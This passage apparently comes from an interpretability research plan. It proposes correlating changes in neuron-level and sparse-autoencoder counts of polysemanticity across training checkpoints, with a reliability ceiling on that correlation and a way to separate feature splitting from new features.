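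Each neuron would get two counts at every checkpoint. The neuron-level count, N, is the number of unrelated word meanings, out of the 200 from Riemenschneider and Frank, on which the neuron scores well. The SAE count, S, is the number of groups of related latents with at least a 1 per cent share on the neuron. The main result would be the correlation, across neurons, between the change in N and the change in S from one checkpoint to the next. A correlation at a single checkpoint would be less useful, because generally very active neurons could score high on both counts.

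Noise limits how high this correlation can be. Let $r_N$ be the correlation between changes in N calculated from two halves of the list of meanings, and $r_S$ the correlation between changes in S from two SAE seeds. If the errors are independent, two methods that measure exactly the same thing would have a correlation of about

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_N\, r_S}.$$

With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the maximum correlation is 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then mean nearly perfect agreement, while 0.1 would mean that the two counts mostly measure different things.

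A rise in both averages across several training runs would be good evidence that neurons become more polysemantic. If only the SAE count rose, the neurons might have taken on features outside the list of meanings, or the SAEs might have split the same features more finely. To tell these apart, the researcher could use the examples that activate the new latents as labels and score the neurons on them at the earlier checkpoints. If the neurons already responded to those examples, that would suggest splitting; otherwise, it would suggest new features.
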